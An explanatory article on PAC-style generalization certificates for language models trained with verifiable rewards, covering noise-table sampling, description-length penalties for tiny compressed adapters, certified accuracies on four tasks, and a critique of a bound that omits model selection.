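The two sources of error can be separated using the model's expected reward on each training prompt, averaged over the m prompts. This average differs from R(h) because the training set contains only some of the possible prompts. Zhu and colleagues call this difference the extrinsic error. The average also differs from R̂(h) because the developer samples only n answers per prompt, and this difference is the intrinsic error.

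For an update fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds both the extrinsic error, which involves m independent values, and the intrinsic error, which involves mn independent answers. Some prompts are harder than others, but the inequality does not require the answers to be identically distributed. If each bound is allowed to fail with probability δ/2, the margins are √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for the extrinsic error and √(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) for the intrinsic error. More answers per prompt reduce only the intrinsic error, so a million answers to ten prompts would show how well the model does on those ten but very little about any others.

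### Sampling as a fixed function of noise

Training chooses h using the prompts, so the bound must hold for every possible update at once, ideally using the same samples. But an answer sampled from one model does not follow another model's distribution, and correcting for this with importance weights can introduce a factor of A^H. Zhu and colleagues instead use the Gumbel-max construction, which separates the randomness in sampling from the model.

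Suppose we want to sample a token from a model that gives each token v probability p_v. We can draw a number U_v uniformly and independently between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, set E_v = −ln U_v, and choose the token with the smallest E_v/p_v. Each ratio is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens p_v times a minute on average. The chance that token v's event comes first is its share of the total rate, which is p_v because the probabilities add up to 1. The usual version chooses the same token by finding the largest ln p_v − ln E_v, where −ln E_v has a Gumbel distribution.

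For example, let the noise for two tokens be 1.2 and 0.4. A model with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 gets ratios of 1.71 and 1.33 and chooses the second token. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and the noise stays the same, the ratios become 1.5 and 2, and the model chooses the first.

Given the prompt and the update, a table of noise with one entry for each token at each position determines the whole answer. The same prompt and noise tables can therefore be used to score every update, much as Ng and Jordan use the same scenarios to score every policy. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) had already analysed problems in which outside random variables determine the trajectory, and separated intrinsic from external errors. Their bounds depend on the smoothness of the environment, the rewards and the policies,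 whereas the bound for language models depends on the number of possible updates.

The noise table may have 400 million entries, but neither the vocabulary size nor the answer length appears in the result. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the final reward, and the union bound is taken over updates rather than answers. The table is not strictly necessary if the developer samples new answers after training, because the update is then fixed before the answers are drawn. In that case, only the extrinsic error needs a union bound.

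A large vocabulary and long answers can still make training harder. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that use their own confidence in an answer as the reward in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They prove that, in the worst case, one round of training on n examples fails on a share of prompts of at least order √(κ ln K/n), apart from logarithmic factors. K is the number of candidate models, and κ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If the probability of the top token is at most 0.9 at each of 100 steps, κ is at least 37,600. The effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. These results concern whether training succeeds. If RLVR training fails, the measured accuracy and the certificate are both low.

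### Charging for the length of the update

Zhu and colleagues give a larger share of the permitted failure probability to updates with shorter descriptions. They encode each update so that no complete message is the beginning of another. If each message of L bits has weight 2^(−L), the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as a PAC-Bayes prior. For a single chosen update, the penalty is log(1/weight).

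Let C be the length of the compressed update in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − (1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The term C ln 2 is the logarithm of 2^C, the number of different C-bit messages, so it corresponds to ln K in the ordinary union bound. The term 2 ln C accounts for specifying the message's length.

With 10,000 prompts, a 100-bit update, 16 answers per prompt and δ = 0.05, the three terms in the numerator are 69.3, 9.2 and 3.7, which add up to 82.2. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives 0.064, and the factor 1 + 1/4 raises the margin to 0.080. A model with a measured accuracy of 70 per cent would therefore have a certified accuracy of 62 per cent.

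Treating each prompt and its n answers as one sample removes the factor 1 + 1/√n. For a fixed update, the average reward of a prompt's answers lies between 0 and 1, and these averages are independent across prompts, so one application of Hoeffding's inequality is enough and the margin falls to 0.064. Splitting the error is useful mainly for seeing whether more prompts or more answers would help.

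### Fitting the update into a kilobyte

With 500,000 prompts, a margin of 0.1 allows an update of about 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. The base model's billions of parameters don't count toward this limit because they are fixed before training. But according to Zhu and colleagues, even the smallest standard LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter for a model with 4 billion parameters is more than 500 times too long. LoRA leaves each weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. An update 500 times as long as the limit would have a margin of about 2.2, which is too large to be informative because accuracy can't exceed 1.

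A much smaller adapter comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their TinyLoRA changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the main directions of W and can be computed from W. The small matrices P₁, …, P_u are random but fixed, so a program can regenerate them from one seed. Training changes only the u numbers v₁, …, v_u, and several weight matrices can share them.

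Morris and colleagues used 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes (208 bits), to raise the score of a model with about 7.6 billion parameters from 76 to 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83 per cent with an adapter of the same size. The researchers suggest that in supervised training the model has to learn the details of each solution, whereas a right-or-wrong reward gives it at most one bit per answer. For an update of this size, with the 7,500 training problems and 16 answers per problem, the formula above would give a margin of about 13 points.

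Zhu and colleagues found that training a tiny adapter directly from rewards often gave poor results. They therefore first train a teacher with a much larger adapter, then use on-policy distillation to pass on its behaviour to a student with a tiny one. The student generates its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. Leaving out distillation lowered the certified accuracy by about 15 per cent on average.

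The student has 16 trainable numbers in each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in all. The last step, quantization, rounds each number to one of five shared values. A variable-length code then uses fewer bits for the values that occur most often. In the programming task, over 80 per cent of the numbers round to one value near zero, so the code needs 0.84 bits per number. Storing the five values takes another 80 bits, and 4 bits identify which of ten rounding schemes the developers used. Coarser rounding loses accuracy, while finer rounding lengthens the update faster than it improves the student.

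### Certificates for four tasks

The base model in the main experiments was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The tasks were solving mathematics problems, writing programs that had to pass unit tests, answering general-knowledge questions from fields such as medicine and law, and translating questions into SQL, a database language. In the SQL task, the model could send trial queries to the database before answering.

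Scoring every training prompt would have taken a lot of compute, so Zhu and colleagues scored 64 answers to each of 4,096 prompts chosen at random. Sampling the prompts adds √(ln(3/δ)/(2 × 4,096)), or 2.2 points at δ = 0.05, to the margin and changes ln(2/δ) to ln(3/δ) in the main formula. The last column of the table applies these formulas to the published counts, also with δ = 0.05.

| Task | Training prompts | Update in bits | Margin in percentage points |
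|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These margins are consistent with the reported certified accuracy, which was 6 to 11 points below the student's accuracy on training prompts. One description of the experiment gives 14,096 scored prompts, apparently a misprint, since that number would give margins of 5 to 10 points. Certified accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy. The SQL task has the smallest margin, even though its update is the longest, because it has five times as many prompts.

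The margins omit a small correction for choosing among rounding schemes. The developers tried ten schemes and reported the best bound. The main formula accounts for this choice through the 4 bits in the update's description, but the error from scoring only 4,096 prompts must also stay within its limit for all ten schemes. A union bound adds ln 10 to the logarithm in that error term and about 0.6 points to each margin.

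### What the certificate does not cover

The certificate applies to the compressed student, although a developer might prefer to deploy the teacher. Compression lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The teacher's adapter is far too long for a useful bound of this kind, so its higher accuracy has no certificate.

New prompts must also come from the same distribution as the training prompts. The SQL data contain about 153 questions for each of 16,583 databases. If a company wants to know how the model will do on new databases, the independent samples are the databases, not the questions. With 16,583 samples instead of 2.5 million, the formula's square root alone would be about 41 points.

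The base model must not depend on the training prompts either. If it had memorised their answers during pretraining, it could get a high certified accuracy after an update of almost no bits and still fail on new questions. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen examples similar to GSM8K in pretraining, which might help explain why so few parameters were enough. The same concern applies to public question sets like those used for the four tasks.

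The certificate also assumes that the environment stays the same. A database that returns the same result for the same query satisfies this condition, but a live web service may change after certification. Zhu and colleagues leave changing environments for future work. Because the bound concerns the checker's reward, certified accuracy in programming refers to how often programs pass their tests, and a program that passes can still contain errors.

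### A theorem without the penalty

In *CEC-Zero*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give a much smaller margin for a model that corrects Chinese spelling. They automatically add errors to correct sentences and train a language model to restore the originals. The reward measures how close a correction is in meaning to the original and how well it agrees with the model's other attempts.

Let J be the expected reward, Ĵ the average reward on N training pairs, and θ\* the trained model. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

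|J(θ\*) − Ĵ(θ\*)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

With 44 million pairs, Lin and colleagues bound the gap between measured and expected loss by 0.0003. Their bound is Hoeffding's inequality for one model fixed in advance. They apply it to a trained model, θ\*, arguing that θ\* is fixed once the data are known and that the inequality therefore holds conditionally on θ\*.

This step fails because conditioning on θ\* changes the distribution of the data. Suppose training produces a model that stores the correct version of every training sentence and returns a blank line for any other input. Its average training reward is 1, and its expected reward on new sentences is close to 0. Given that training produced this model, every training reward is certain to be 1, so the rewards are no longer the independent draws with mean J(θ\*) that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

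A longer version of the proof adds that θ\* depends on the data only through Ĵ. This does not help, because choosing a model for its high Ĵ is the same selection problem as choosing the best of many policies by their recorded returns.

The missing term accounts for training's choice among possible models. For K possible models, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2K/δ), and an update of C bits adds C ln 2 + 2 ln C to the numerator. If training can change all the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model, stored in 16 bits each, the margin becomes about 42 on a scale from 0 to 1. That bound is vacuous, and the true gap could still be small. A margin of 0.0003 would allow an update of only about three bits, while an update of 12,000 bits would have a margin of about 0.01.

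The theorem also assumes that the training pairs are independent, but the method makes several corrupted copies of each sentence. The independent units are the 38 million original sentences, so this mistake alone barely changes the bound. A more serious problem is that the theorem is stated for the true distribution of noisy inputs, while the training errors are artificial. Even a correct bound for the training pairs would not cover human errors that differ from the artificial ones.

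### Testing on prompts that training never used

The same formula holds if Ĵ is the average over N held-out examples that were not used to train or choose the model. The model is then independent of these examples, so conditioning on it does not change their distribution. The formula needs no term for the size of the model.

One of Lin and colleagues' test sets, from the spelling corpus CSCD-NS, has 25,000 sentences. If no decision depended on this set, the margin for the average of a score between 0 and 1 would be 0.9 percentage points. For their customer-service set of 2,100 sentences, it would be 3.0 points. A margin of 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points, would require about 20 million held-out sentences. These margins apply to averages over sentences, such as the share corrected perfectly, but not directly to the paper's F₁ scores, which combine precision and recall.

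Lin and colleagues used 3,000 sentences from another benchmark, LEMON, to rank trial settings, so LEMON is not fully held out. Their search grid has ten settings with three possible values each, which makes 59,049 combinations. For a single model, 3,000 sentences give a margin of 2.5 points. A union bound over all the combinations raises the margin to only 4.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues also use fresh examples this way to test their students on other tasks. With 4,096 new prompts and 64 answers to each, their formula gives a margin of 2.4 points and has no description-length term. The lower limit on accuracy was 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy for the student trained on mathematics and tested on general knowledge, and 4.0 points below it for the student trained on SQL and tested on mathematics. This kind of test can cover a new prompt distribution, but it requires new prompts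 whose answers a checker can score.

Held-out prompts could also have certified the teachers. Each training run lasted 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so it used at most 12,800 prompts. Even if the final teacher and student were trained on different prompts, their two runs used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. Reserving 4,096 of the remaining prompts before training would have given a one-sided margin of 1.9 points for either model, without compression.

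A held-out set can give a smaller margin even when data are scarce. With 10,000 prompts, reserving 1,000 gives a margin of 3.9 points, while the compression bound gives 8.0 for the 100-bit update trained on all of them. The compression bound is useful when every prompt has already influenced training. It also gives a reason to trust a training score, since an update of 3,426 bits is too short to store separate answers to 504,885 programming problems.
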